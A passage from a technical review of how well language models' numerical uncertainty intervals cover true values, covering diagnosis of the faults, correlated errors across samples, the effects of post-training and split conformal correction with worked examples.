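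When Hobor and colleagues pooled the reasoning models' results on the population statistics, the intervals became wider with more effort but didn't contain the true value significantly more often. For some models, refusals make the effort levels harder to compare. Gemini 3 Pro declined about a fifth of the questions at low effort and none at high effort, so its error rose at least partly because it was answering harder questions. Opus 4.5 answered almost everything at every level, and its error barely changed.

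A likely explanation is that reasoning helps when the prompt gives the model background information to reason about. Qin and Andriushchenko included background when they measured the effect of reasoning effort, while the population questions came with none. Renda and colleagues also supplied no background, and they likewise found that effort made no important difference for o4-mini. Running the same questions with and without background at each level of effort would test this explanation.

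In the forecasting benchmark, background information generally improved both coverage and the interval score. Access to search helped further, and it helped the weaker open models most. The strongest models gained less, possibly because the background already contained most of what they needed.

Hobor and colleagues found the opposite in a small experiment that gave models web search on 25 questions per source. They compared the errors of the single best estimates, not the coverage of the intervals. Search improved the estimate on only 39.8% of the questions. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, but didn't change significantly for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2's error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, though with 32 comparable questions this could be chance. The methods section lists six models, but the results cover only four.

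The type of question could also explain this difference. A search may find the exact figure if it was reported in the news, but if no one has published the statistic, it can only find something similar, such as a national rate for a different age group or definition, and the model may give that number too much weight. Users should therefore consider whether the exact quantity is likely to have been published before they turn search on.

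Adding material to a prompt can also make a model's answers more consistent without making them more accurate. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to predict how planned changes would affect the performance of machine-learning models that predict toxicity. When the prompt contained only a description of the experiment, two forecasts of the same result differed by 0.0100 on average. Adding an AI agent's explanation of why the change should work reduced the difference to 0.0036, but the average error barely changed, from 0.0206 to 0.0204. An explanation taken from a different run had nearly the same effect. Adding text with no useful information about the answer could therefore narrow an interval built from repeated samples.

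Rewording the question does little to reduce errors of this kind. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* found that the model's errors were about as correlated across different wordings as across repeats of the same prompt. Averaging over wordings therefore removed no more of the shared error than averaging over repeats.

### Results for newer models

Coverage figures at different nominal levels are hard to compare directly, so the last column of the table gives the factor by which the intervals would have to widen to reach their nominal level. We calculate it assuming that errors are normally distributed and that all the intervals are too narrow by the same factor.

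| Study | Models | Quantity | Nominal level | Coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobor and colleagues | Mostly late 2025, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44% | 3.4 to 17 times |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 2025 to early 2026, up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Numbers in the news, with search | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
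| Ning and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | Results of machine-learning experiments | 80% | 51% | 1.8 times |

The figure from Ning and colleagues comes from a second set of experiments, in which the model predicted how changes to a training procedure would affect results on 24 datasets. Adding an explanation made the intervals 21% wider, but coverage was 49.3%, compared with 51.4% without it. The difference is too small to show that explanations lower coverage, but wider intervals without higher coverage suggest that the extra width was in the wrong places. Fewer than half of the explanation cards had any content, so this was a weak test of good background material.

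The most recent evidence comes from *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), which asked twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to estimate the effect of one variable on another in artificial datasets. Many questions required a 95% interval, and the models could write and run code. They calculated these intervals rather than stating them from memory, so the results belong in a different category from those in the table. Only 39% of the 2,231 intervals contained the true value. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 46%.

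Coverage was 79% when the tables showed the variables directly and 29% when noisy measurements replaced some of them. Most models calculated their intervals with a textbook formula or the bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on randomly redrawn rows. Both methods measure how much the estimate would vary with a different sample, but as usually applied, they don't account for noise that shifts every estimate in the same direction.

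Leban and colleagues report that 72% of the misses were centred on the truth but too narrow, and that these intervals would typically have needed to be 2.7 times as wide. However, they divide each error by one plus the size of the quantity, so almost any estimate of a small effect counts as accurate. In one of their examples, Claude Fable 5.1 estimated an effect of about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013, but the true effect was −0.121. They count this as an acceptable estimate with a narrow interval, although the true effect was seven times as large. The share of misses caused by a wrong estimate is therefore probably higher than they report.

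Model generations can't be compared cleanly across these studies, because each study uses different questions. Within single studies, larger and newer models usually do better. Qin and Andriushchenko found higher coverage in newer generations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Hobor and colleagues found higher coverage in larger models of the same family.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found an exception in long-range forecasts. It compared 27 models on matched questions about the same simulated worlds. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions, with a correlation of 0.45 between capability and forecast quality. When the models instead gave five quantiles for a quantity, scored with CRPS, the correlation at a long horizon was −0.42. The question format didn't cause this reversal, because the more capable models did better again when the researchers used the same quantiles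 to calculate the probability of crossing a single threshold. Their forecasts were worse in the upper tail, where a single threshold reveals little about how far the outcome exceeded the forecast. A model's record on yes-or-no questions can therefore mislead someone who needs an upper bound, such as a hospital planning for a surge in patients.

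## Why intervals miss the true value, and how to find the cause

Intervals miss too often for three main reasons. The centre may be off in the same direction on most questions, the spread may be too small for the model's typical error, or the spread may fail to grow on harder questions. Each lowers coverage, so coverage alone can't show which is the cause. The first problem is fixed by shifting the intervals, the second by widening all of them, and the third by widening only those on hard questions.

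### Telling the faults apart

Diagnosis starts from standardized errors. For question i, let yᵢ be the true value, mᵢ the centre of the interval and sᵢ the model's standard deviation:

zᵢ = (yᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

If the model gives only bounds, the standard deviation of the matching normal distribution is the interval's width divided by 3.92 for a 95% interval, or by 3.29 for a 90% interval. Quantities that range over many orders of magnitude should be converted to logarithms first. For a well-calibrated model with normal errors, the values of z (each error divided by its standard deviation) have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

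Suppose a model's spread, measured as a standard deviation, is half its typical error. Its 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations from the centre, which is only 0.98 typical errors. Normally distributed errors stay within that distance 67% of the time, so the interval contains the true value 67% of the time. If the spread is a third of the typical error, coverage falls to 49%.

The other two faults can produce the same 67%:

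| Fault | Mean of z | Standard deviation of z | Where the misses fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre too low by about 1.5 standard deviations | 1.5 | 1.0 | 33% of true values above the interval, almost none below |
| Spread half the typical error | 0 | 2.0 | 16% above, 16% below |
| Same spread everywhere, but errors 3.8 times as large on the harder half | 0 | 2.8 | 5% of the easier half, 61% of the harder half |

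**Centres that are consistently too high or too low** shift the peak of a histogram of z to one side of zero. The median of z measures this shift more reliably than the mean, which one extreme answer can dominate. The median is more useful when calculated separately for each subject, because opposite errors can cancel when subjects are combined. Hobor and colleagues' models guessed too low on health percentages, while those of Renda and colleagues tended to guess too high, so a test set that mixed such questions could have a median near zero.

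**A spread that is too small** makes the histogram too wide. If the errors are normal, the intervals would have to widen by a factor equal to the standard deviation of z. The median size of z, ignoring its sign, is less sensitive to extreme errors and should be about 0.67 when the spread is right. If the spread is half the typical error at every level, a plot of coverage against nominal level rises from 59% at the 90% level to 67% at 95% and 80% at 99%. A flat line suggests another cause.

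**A spread that doesn't follow difficulty** shows up in a plot of error size against interval width, like the one Qin and Andriushchenko drew for their forecasts. The rank correlation between the two summarizes the plot, but even a perfect forecaster scores well below 1, because some wide intervals have small errors by luck. Grouping the questions by width and comparing the typical error in each group is easier to interpret. If one group's intervals are twice as wide as another's, its errors should be about twice as large. If all the widths are nearly equal, the questions have to be grouped by something else known in advance, such as the subject.

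A model can also base its stated uncertainty on a weak guide to accuracy. In *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (2026), language models predicted a property of a molecule from examples in the prompt and stated a standard deviation for each prediction. They tended to state smaller standard deviations for molecules that more closely resembled one of the examples. With 30 examples, the median rank correlation between resemblance and stated standard deviation was −0.56. The correlation between resemblance and actual error was only −0.21, so the models relied on resemblance more than they should have.

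Repeating the question did little to fix this. Depending on the experiment, three repeats agreed exactly for between 0.7% and 33% of the molecules, so an interval built from the repeats alone would have had zero width for those molecules. When the variance between repeats was added to the stated variance, the median change in the rank correlation between spread and error was zero across 126 experimental settings. The correlation did improve on one dataset, ESOL, which covers the solubility of compounds in water. It rose in all 42 settings there, but by a median of only 0.03.

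### FermiEval, where coverage barely changes with the level

Epstein and colleagues published FermiEval, a set of order-of-magnitude questions, in October 2025. Its 500 test questions come from the Science Olympiad, a competition for school students, and every answer is a power of ten. One question asks how many feet of wrapping would label all the soup cans that fit in an Olympic pool. The answer is 6, meaning 10⁶ feet. For the stated intervals, the researchers allowed brief reasoning and requested two whole numbers, L and U, to give an interval from 10^L to 10^U.

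The results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, were:

| Nominal level | Coverage, stated | Coverage, first token | Interval score, stated | Interval score, first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

With 500 questions, the stated figures have a standard error of about 2 points, so the dip at 95% may be chance. The lack of any clear rise is harder to explain by chance. Epstein and colleagues report the same broadly flat pattern for the other models they tested.

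The scores also show how far the intervals missed. At the 99% level, each order of magnitude by which an interval misses adds 200 to the score. The average score was 238 and 36% of the answers fell outside their intervals, so those answers lay, on average, about three orders of magnitude beyond the nearest bound. A few enormous misses could account for much of this, since the benchmark allows answers from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰. The centres of the intervals may therefore be a large part of the problem, and a histogram of z would show whether they tend to be too high or too low.

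The first-token method uses a second prompt that asks for only a whole number. GPT-4o-mini's vocabulary has single tokens for numbers of up to three digits, so the first token of the reply usually contains the whole exponent. The method takes the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens, keeps those that are whole numbers, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. It then builds the smallest set of these numbers whose total probability exceeds the nominal level.

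This method needs one request and no questions with known answers, but the list of 20 tokens cuts off the tails of the distribution. A negative exponent also normally begins with a separate minus sign, so that token doesn't indicate the number that follows. Epstein and colleagues add that the method doesn't guarantee any particular coverage and is sensitive to temperature and prompt length. Among commercial models, they could apply it only to GPT-4o-mini, because the other interfaces didn't return enough probabilities.

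The model could write some reasoning before stating an interval, but the first-token probabilities were taken before any reasoning. Part of the gain in coverage over stated intervals may therefore come from leaving out the reasoning, which tends to concentrate probability on fewer final answers.

At the 90% level, the first-token intervals contained more of the answers (85% against 63%) but scored worse (33.3 against 27.9) because they were wider. Unless they missed by a greater total distance, which is unlikely given that they missed less often, they must have been at least 5.4 orders of magnitude wider on average. At the 99% level, the penalty for a miss is ten times as large, so having fewer misses outweighed the extra width.

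Some of that width comes from how the method turns a set into an interval. If the set contains the exponents 3, 4 and 12, the interval used for scoring runs from 3 to 12 and is penalized for a width of 9. But the method measures coverage on the set itself, so a true exponent of 8 counts as a miss even though the interval contains it. The score also favours equal-tailed intervals over sets of the most likely values. A fairer comparison would take the interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles of the first-token distribution and use it for both coverage and the score.

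### The truncation theory

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation for the flat coverage called the perception tunnel. They assume that the model has inferred a distribution F for the answer, but that each reply is based on only one unbroken part of F, as if that part were the whole distribution. The part holds a share β of the probability and begins at a random position I, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 − β.

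For an interval with nominal level 1 − α, the model leaves out a share α/2 at each end of the part it uses. Measured on the full distribution, the bounds L and U lie at

F(L) = I + β × α/2

F(U) = I + β × (1 − α/2)

Subtracting one from the other removes I. If the true value behaves like a draw from F,

coverage = F(U) − F(L) = β × (1 − α)

For example, suppose β is 0.65 and one reply uses the part of F between its 20% and 85% quantiles. The model's "90%" interval runs from the 23.25% quantile to the 81.75% quantile and contains 58.5% of the full distribution. One line in the paper's appendix has (1 − α)/β instead of β(1 − α). This must be a slip, because a 99% interval would then contain more than 100% of the distribution when β is 0.65.

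The formula predicts that coverage approaches β, not 100%, as the nominal level approaches 100%. GPT-4o-mini's 64% at the 99% level gives β = 0.64/0.99, or about 0.65. The other two levels can then test the theory, and so can two rival explanations fitted to the same 64%:

| Nominal level | Observed | Truncation, β ≈ 0.65 | Same interval whatever the level | Normal spread too small by a constant factor |
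|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 58% | 64% | 44% |
| 95% | 59% | 61% | 64% | 51% |

The data clearly contradict a normal distribution that is too narrow by a constant factor, but they can't distinguish the truncation theory from the simpler explanation that the model writes much the same interval whatever level the prompt names. Each explanation is off by about 5 points at one level, and the standard error at each level is about 2 points before allowing for error in the fit. Asking for 50% intervals would be a much better test, because coverage should be 32% under the truncation theory but near 64% if the model ignores the level. In Qin and Andriushchenko's forecasting tests, newer models widened their intervals at higher levels, so ignoring the level can't be the general explanation.

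The theory also assumes that F is right. If the model's whole distribution is in the wrong place, that error makes the fitted β small. The first-token results suggest that this happens to some extent. The 99% sets contained only 90% of the true values, even though they came from the model's own distribution over the answers, with no random part cut out. The limit of 20 tokens could explain some of that shortfall, but probably not much unless the missing tokens held a lot of probability.

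If the theory is correct, repeated questions can recover the missing tails. The user asks for a 90% interval many times, then takes the 5% quantile of all the lower bounds and the 95% quantile of all the upper bounds. This works for any β. Across replies, F(L) is spread evenly over a range of length 1 − β that starts at βα/2, so its α/2 quantile is

βα/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2

which is where the lower bound belongs. Epstein and colleagues prove this for continuous distributions but report no experiment with it. It would take about 200 requests per question at the 99% level, where the lower bound is a 0.5% quantile. Even then, it would recover only the model's own distribution, including any mistake in its centre.

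### Why more samples don't remove a shared error

Averaging reduces errors only to the extent that they differ. If each of K answers has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ,

variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Averaging 20 answers cuts the typical error by 78% if their errors are independent, but by only about 2% if the errors have a correlation of 0.95. At that correlation, even unlimited samples would cut the error by less than 3%.

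Answers sampled from one model share its systematic mistakes, so *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) uses disagreement between samples only as a first filter. It flags estimates that vary widely and requires those that agree to pass separate checks against knowledge of the subject.

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, a November 2026 audit, measured how strong this dependence is. The models received the names and descriptions of the variables in a regression and gave a normal distribution for each coefficient (the effect of one variable on the outcome with the others held fixed). For real data, the "true" coefficients came from a regression on the full dataset. The audit compared the errors of different answers across all the coefficients in a dataset.

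The errors had correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 across all the recorded answers, including those from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Rewording the question made little difference:

| Correlation between errors | California housing | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Across six wordings | 0.993 | 0.971 |
| Across repeats of one wording | 0.986 | 0.987 |

More answers did not improve the estimates either. On the diabetes data, the distance between the average answer and the true coefficients was 0.72 with both one answer and 20. On California housing, it rose from 1.15 to 1.16. Averaging 60 answers from 20 model-written wordings brought the estimates slightly closer to the truth on the diabetes data but moved them further away on the two housing datasets.

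Pooling several answers makes intervals worse if the user treats the answers as independent evidence. One standard method multiplies their distributions together, which divides the variance by the number of answers when the distributions have equal spreads. The interval from 20 answers is then about 22% as wide as the interval from one. In the audit, pooling 20 answers this way cut the coverage of nominal 90% intervals from 76% to 10% on the diabetes data, and from 42% to zero on California housing.

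For example, suppose each answer states a standard deviation s, and the answers vary by s around a centre that is s/2 too high. A single 90% interval contains the true value 86% of the time. Pooling the answers as if they were independent narrows the interval around the same wrong centre, so coverage falls to 49% with 11 answers and 3% with 50.

Adding the variance between answers to the average stated variance keeps the interval from shrinking without justification. In the audit, coverage then stayed about level as answers accumulated. However, this method can't measure the error the answers share.

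**Stated spreads in the audit.** The audit also compared the stated spreads with the errors. The median size of z should be about 0.67:

| Dataset and number of coefficients | Claude Opus 4.7, median size of z | Coverage of 95% intervals | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, median size of z | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing (8) | 0.95 | 88% | 2.82 | 50% |
| Diabetes (10) | 0.50 | 100% | 0.79 | 90% |
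| Breast cancer (10) | 2.00 | 40% | 4.59 | 10% |
| Artificial data with random coefficients (6) | 1.38 | 67% | 2.59 | 50% |

With so few coefficients, one hit or miss changes coverage by 10 points or more. California housing is still a useful example, because the two models' estimates were almost equally far from the truth, at 1.095 and 1.099, and their errors had a correlation of 0.99. The difference in coverage must therefore come mainly from the stated spread, which was much smaller for Flash-Lite than for Claude Opus 4.7.

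According to the audit, much of the shared error arose because the models misread the question. They tended to report how a variable relates to the outcome on its own, not its effect with the other variables held fixed. These can differ greatly in housing data, for example, because homes with more rooms may also be in richer areas. On California housing, the difference between the two quantities accounted for 97% of the squared error, and removing it lowered the correlations between models' errors from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. Stating the correct definition in the prompt and supplying the correlations between variables barely helped on the real California data.

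This explanation is incomplete, because the correlations stayed above 0.95 after the same adjustment on the artificial data with random coefficients. The models also tended to give round, textbook-like values, with only 28 distinct numbers among 306 answers, but adding small random amounts to undo the rounding barely changed the correlations.

The audit concerns regression coefficients, and most of its larger experiments used only Flash-Lite, so the exact correlations may not carry over to forecasts or facts. But the errors of a third model it tested, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, were also strongly correlated with those of the other two. Agreement between models from different companies is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and finding a mistake they all share requires information from outside the models.

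### How post-training changes the spread

Post-training includes instruction tuning on example answers and often reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that prove correct. Lovering et al. and Jang et al. found that post-training concentrates a model's probabilities, and newer experiments show how strong this effect can be.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 15 open models for a random whole number from 1 to 30, before and after instruction tuning. Token probabilities gave the distributions without any sampling error. All 15 became less even. The table converts the entropy of four of them into the number of equally likely answers it corresponds to:

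| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 28 | 24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 29 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29 | 1 |

When asked for a random number after tuning, Gemma-3-4B gave 17 practically every time. Sampling settings didn't cause this, since a top-p of 0.95 typically moved only 3.5% of the probability. The base model's preferences didn't predict the tuned model's favourite. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, favoured 17 before tuning but gave 15 more than 99% of the time afterwards. These results show that a tuned model's samples can agree almost perfectly without any evidence for the answer, though they don't measure coverage, because a random number has no true value.

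Jang and colleagues tested the cause more directly by scaling up or down the change that tuning makes to a model's weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, the distance from the target distribution was 0.198 with none of the change, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. The prompt stayed the same, so the change in the weights must have caused the increase.

Questions with right answers are closer to the estimation problems that intervals are used for. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 answers to each mathematics question from two small Qwen models, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions. Training made the final answers less varied at every level of difficulty. On questions the original model almost never solved, training often made the model settle on a wrong answer. An interval built from its samples would therefore be narrower after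 training on the hardest questions, where it should be widest.

The first-token method may be vulnerable to the same effect. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy of the first token fell steadily as Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, was trained by reinforcement learning on scores from an existing reward model. The prompts were general instructions, not numerical questions.

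Other studies measure how well a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right, without building intervals. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on average after tuning, but calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 13.1%. Adding the standard chat formatting raised calibration error by another 2.7%.

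The type of post-training seems to affect calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and the one tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the one also trained with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The paper attributes this to the training objective, since preference optimization doesn't reward a model for giving accurate probabilities.

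Tuning doesn't always make calibration worse. When models sorted users' requests into categories in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), tuning worsened calibration for five of eight models and improved it for three. For Qwen2.5-3B, calibration error fell from 0.220 to 0.085. Testing both the base and tuned versions on the intended task is therefore safer than assuming the base model will be better calibrated.

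The most direct evidence on numerical forecasts shows a different kind of fault, in which post-training makes some forecasts much worse when exponential growth reverses. *Is Capability a Liability?* compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 at two sizes. The models saw the first 60 steps of simulated epidemics, in which cases grew exponentially, and gave quantiles for up to 210 steps ahead. A public-health measure later made cases fall. At the longest horizon, post-training made the CRPS at least ten times worse for 41% of these series in the 70-billion-parameter model and for 63% in the 405-billion-parameter model. No series got worse by that much when growth was linear and didn't reverse.

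Across the wider set of models in that study, the more capable ones extended the growth further and placed their upper quantiles far too high, while their lower quantiles stayed about the same. This made their distributions wider, so a small spread can't explain the poor scores. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazil's hyperinflation in the late 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform might stabilize prices but followed the trend anyway, and its median forecast was about seven million times the actual value. That forecast needed a much lower centre, because widening it equally on both sides would have raised an upper bound that was already far too high.

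## Correcting intervals with questions whose answers are known

Someone who knows the true answers to a few dozen questions can measure how much wider a model's intervals needed to be to contain them, then widen the intervals for new questions by the same amount. Split conformal correction does this and guarantees average coverage at or above the nominal level, for any model and any shape of its errors. It is called "split" because the calibration set, used only for the correction, is kept separate from the questions used to develop the prompt or train the model.

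### The rank argument

The method gives each question a conformal score, a number that is larger the worse the true value fits the interval. (This is not the interval score, which grades a finished interval.) With n calibration questions and a nominal level of 1 − α, the steps are:

1. Fix the model, the prompt and the formula for the conformal score.
2. Ask the model for an interval on every calibration question and compute the scores.
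3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new question, include every value whose score would be no larger than q.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that swapping the new question with any calibration question would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Random draws from one pool of questions satisfy it. The same formula produces all the scores, so they are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new question's score is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1. The corrected interval contains the true value exactly when that rank is k or lower, so

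P(the interval contains the true value) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Ties can only raise this probability. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the proof in a few lines, and the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) derives the result in several ways.

The rule uses n + 1 to include the new question along with the n calibration questions. With ten calibration questions, the ordinary 80% quantile is the eighth smallest score, which would give coverage of only 8/11, or 73%. The rule takes the ninth smallest, which gives 9/11, or 82%.

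### An example with nine questions

Suppose a model predicts how many minutes household repairs will take, with an 80% interval for each. Nine of the repairs are finished. For an interval from l to u with midpoint m, two common conformal scores are

distance outside = max(l − y, y − u)

scaled error = |y − m| / (u − l)

The distance is negative when the true value y lies inside the interval.

| Stated interval | Actual time | Distance outside | Scaled error |
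|---|---|---|---|
| 15–25 | 16 | −1 | 0.40 |
| 20–30 | 28 | −2 | 0.30 |
| 30–40 | 42 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 40–60 | 66 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 50–70 | 82 | 12 | 1.10 |
| 60–80 | 71 | −9 | 0.05 |
| 80–110 | 75 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 100–140 | 150 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 200–280 | 308 | 28 | 0.85 |

Only three of the nine intervals contain the actual time. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the correction uses the eighth smallest score. For the distances, that score is 12 minutes, so every new interval gains 12 minutes at each end. For the scaled errors, it is 0.85, so every new interval runs from m − 0.85 × width to m + 0.85 × width, which makes it 1.7 times as wide as the original.

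A new interval of 20 to 30 minutes becomes 8 to 42 with the first correction and 16.5 to 33.5 with the second, scaled correction. An interval of 200 to 280 minutes becomes 188 to 292 with the first and 172 to 308 with the second. In this example, the scaled correction gives the narrower interval when the stated width is below about 34 minutes and the wider one when it is above that.

### Adding a fixed amount or multiplying the width

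The scaled correction keeps intervals wider on questions where the model's stated uncertainty is higher, so it works best when those questions are in fact harder. Suppose the model's stated standard deviation is 0.5 on half of the questions and 2 on the other half. The table gives the results of correcting its 90% intervals with a large calibration set, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Typical error where the interval is narrow and wide | Correction | Coverage on narrow and wide | Average width | Interval score |
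|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | Fixed amount | 99% and 81% | 7.9 | 11.6 |
| 1 and 4 | Scaled | 90% and 90% | 8.2 | 10.3 |
| 2 and 2 | Fixed amount | 81% and 99% | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| 2 and 2 | Scaled | 80% and 100% | 12.8 | 14.7 |

In the first two rows, the errors grow with the stated widths. The fixed amount gives slightly narrower intervals on average, but only by covering too few of the hard questions, and its interval score is worse. In the last two rows, the widths are unrelated to difficulty, so scaling must widen the narrow intervals so much that the wide ones become enormous. The plot of error size against interval width used to diagnose undercoverage is therefore also a good guide to choosing the score.

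Scaling fails when the model gives an interval of zero width, because the score divides by zero and no multiplier can widen such an interval on a new question. Language models can easily produce these intervals, since their repeated answers may agree exactly. Epstein and colleagues instruct models to give the same lower and upper exponent when they are sure of a power of ten, so the distance score suits their benchmark better. Setting a minimum width before looking at the calibration answers also avoids the problem.

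A fixed correction of twelve units may be sensible for a repair time but absurd for an inflation rate, so when the questions cover different kinds of quantities, the bounds need to be converted to logarithms first. Moving each bound outward by q on the log scale multiplies the upper bound by e^q and divides the lower bound by e^q. If the model's intervals are too wide, q is negative and the correction narrows them, which can push the lower bound of an already narrow interval above its upper bound.

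Neither score handles a consistent bias well, because both extend the interval in both directions. If the true values are nearly always above the interval, correcting each bound separately works better, using l − y for the lower bound and y − u for the upper one, each at the level 1 − α/2. Each bound then fails at most α/2 of the time. For a 95% interval, this requires at least 39 calibration questions.

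### Rescaling without a guarantee

A simpler repair multiplies every stated standard deviation by a constant c. For normal errors, the best-fitting constant is

c = √(average of z²)

where z is the error divided by the stated standard deviation. Thirty questions are enough to estimate c to within about 13%, and the result is a whole distribution, from which the user can read intervals at any level.

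Rescaling by c is weak because it assumes the errors have a particular shape. Suppose nine errors in ten have a standard deviation of 1 and the tenth has one of 10, while the model always gives 1. Then c is 3.3, and the rescaled 90% intervals cover 94% of the true values, while the 99% intervals cover only 96%. Conformal correction with scaled errors also multiplies every width by one number, but it takes that number from the sorted scores at the required level, so a few very large errors don't distort it in the same way.

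For token probabilities, the equivalent is to change the temperature after the model has returned them. Epstein and colleagues describe doing this with the first-token probabilities and then rebuilding the interval. They choose the single temperature with the lowest average interval score across all training questions and nominal levels. This needs no new requests to the model, but it can't move a misplaced distribution or restore tokens missing from the list of 20. A user can rescale first and then apply a conformal correction, as long as the two steps use different questions.

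### How many calibration questions are enough

When k is n + 1, there is no kth smallest score among the n, and *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) notes that the cutoff and the interval are then infinite. A finite interval needs at least (1 − α)/α calibration questions, which is 9 for a 90% interval, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

The minimum gives valid coverage on average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. With one particular set, the coverage on future questions may be higher or lower than that average. If the questions are independent and the scores have no ties, this coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, regardless of the model. This is because each score's percentile among all possible scores is uniform between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the k-th smallest of these n percentiles.

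| Calibration questions | Score that sets the 95% correction | Average coverage | Range for nine calibration sets in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Largest | 95.0% | 85.4% to 99.7% |
| 30 | Largest | 96.8% | 90.5% to 99.8% |
| 99 | 5th largest | 95.0% | 91.0% to 98.0% |
| 500 | 25th largest | 95.0% | 93.3% to 96.5% |

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) calls coverage well below the nominal level a bad calibration event, and notes that the usual guarantee controls only mean coverage. With 19 calibration questions, the chance that coverage falls below 90% is about one in seven.

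A user who wants more assurance can run the correction at a stricter level, as Angelopoulos and colleagues describe. For example, if the largest of 59 scores sets the correction, there is a 95% chance that coverage on future questions is at least 95%. With 30 scores, the chance is 79%.

A finite test set adds further noise to measured coverage. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the exact distribution of measured coverage for a test batch of any size and uses it to choose the size of the calibration set. With 30 calibration questions and 70 test questions, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so a result of 91% does not show that the correction has failed. Small datasets may also explain why the coverage of corrected intervals for ratings of reasoning fell below 90% in *Analyzing Uncertainty of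 LLM-as-a-Judge*.

### Corrected results for language models

On the order-of-magnitude questions of FermiEval, Epstein and colleagues corrected stated intervals with the distance score. Coverage, which had stayed near 65% even at the 99% level, came close to nominal for all the models. The interval scores fell as follows:

| Nominal level | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | Grok 4 Fast | Average reduction |
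|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.0 to 21.6 | 27.9 to 20.8 | 28.9 to 23.3 | 25.2% |
| 95% | 63.7 to 43.6 | 55.6 to 42.7 | 59.3 to 42.6 | 27.8% |
| 99% | 321.9 to 122.2 | 237.6 to 109.0 | 318.6 to 125.3 | 59.4% |

The 54% improvement reported in the paper's abstract matches the result for GPT-4o-mini at the 99% level. The gain is largest at that level because the uncorrected intervals hardly widened as the level rose, while the penalty for each miss grew tenfold between 90% and 99%. For GPT-4o-mini, the corrected intervals also scored better than the first-token intervals at every level.

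The corrected intervals may still be of little practical use. If 5 of the 500 test answers remain outside GPT-4o-mini's 99% intervals, a score of 109 means that either the intervals span more than 24 orders of magnitude on average, or those five answers fall outside by an average of more than 40 orders of magnitude. The distance score also adds the same number of powers of ten to the interval for every question, including questions the model can answer exactly.

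Hobor and colleagues used scaled errors for their population statistics, whose units range from percentages to salaries. For each combination of model, reasoning effort and data source, they set aside 30% of the answers for calibration and tested on the rest. Coverage rose from 9–44% to near 95% for most combinations.

They divide the error of the model's point estimate by the full width of its interval. The resulting multipliers were typically between 2 and 5. The corrected interval extends by the multiplier times the old width on each side of the estimate, so it is 4 to 10 times as wide as the original. They interpret the multipliers as meaning that intervals need to be two to five times as wide, which understates the widening by half. For example, if a model estimates a share of 18% with an interval from 15% to 21%, a multiplier of 3 gives an interval from 0% to 36%. A multiplier of 5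 raises the upper bound to 48%.

With 100 questions per source, each calibration set had at most 30 answers, so the largest score determined the correction. One misread question or wrong unit could widen every interval in the group. Refusals made some sets smaller. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 calibration answers per group, but a 95% interval needs at least 19. Using the largest of 15 scores guarantees only 93.75% coverage (15/16).

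Near-nominal coverage after correction is weak evidence about the quality of the models in either study. The calibration and test questions came from the same pool, and if they were split at random, the correction gives the right average coverage, by the rank argument, even for a model that answers with random numbers. Interval width and interval score are better measures of success.

### When the known answers are in the prompt

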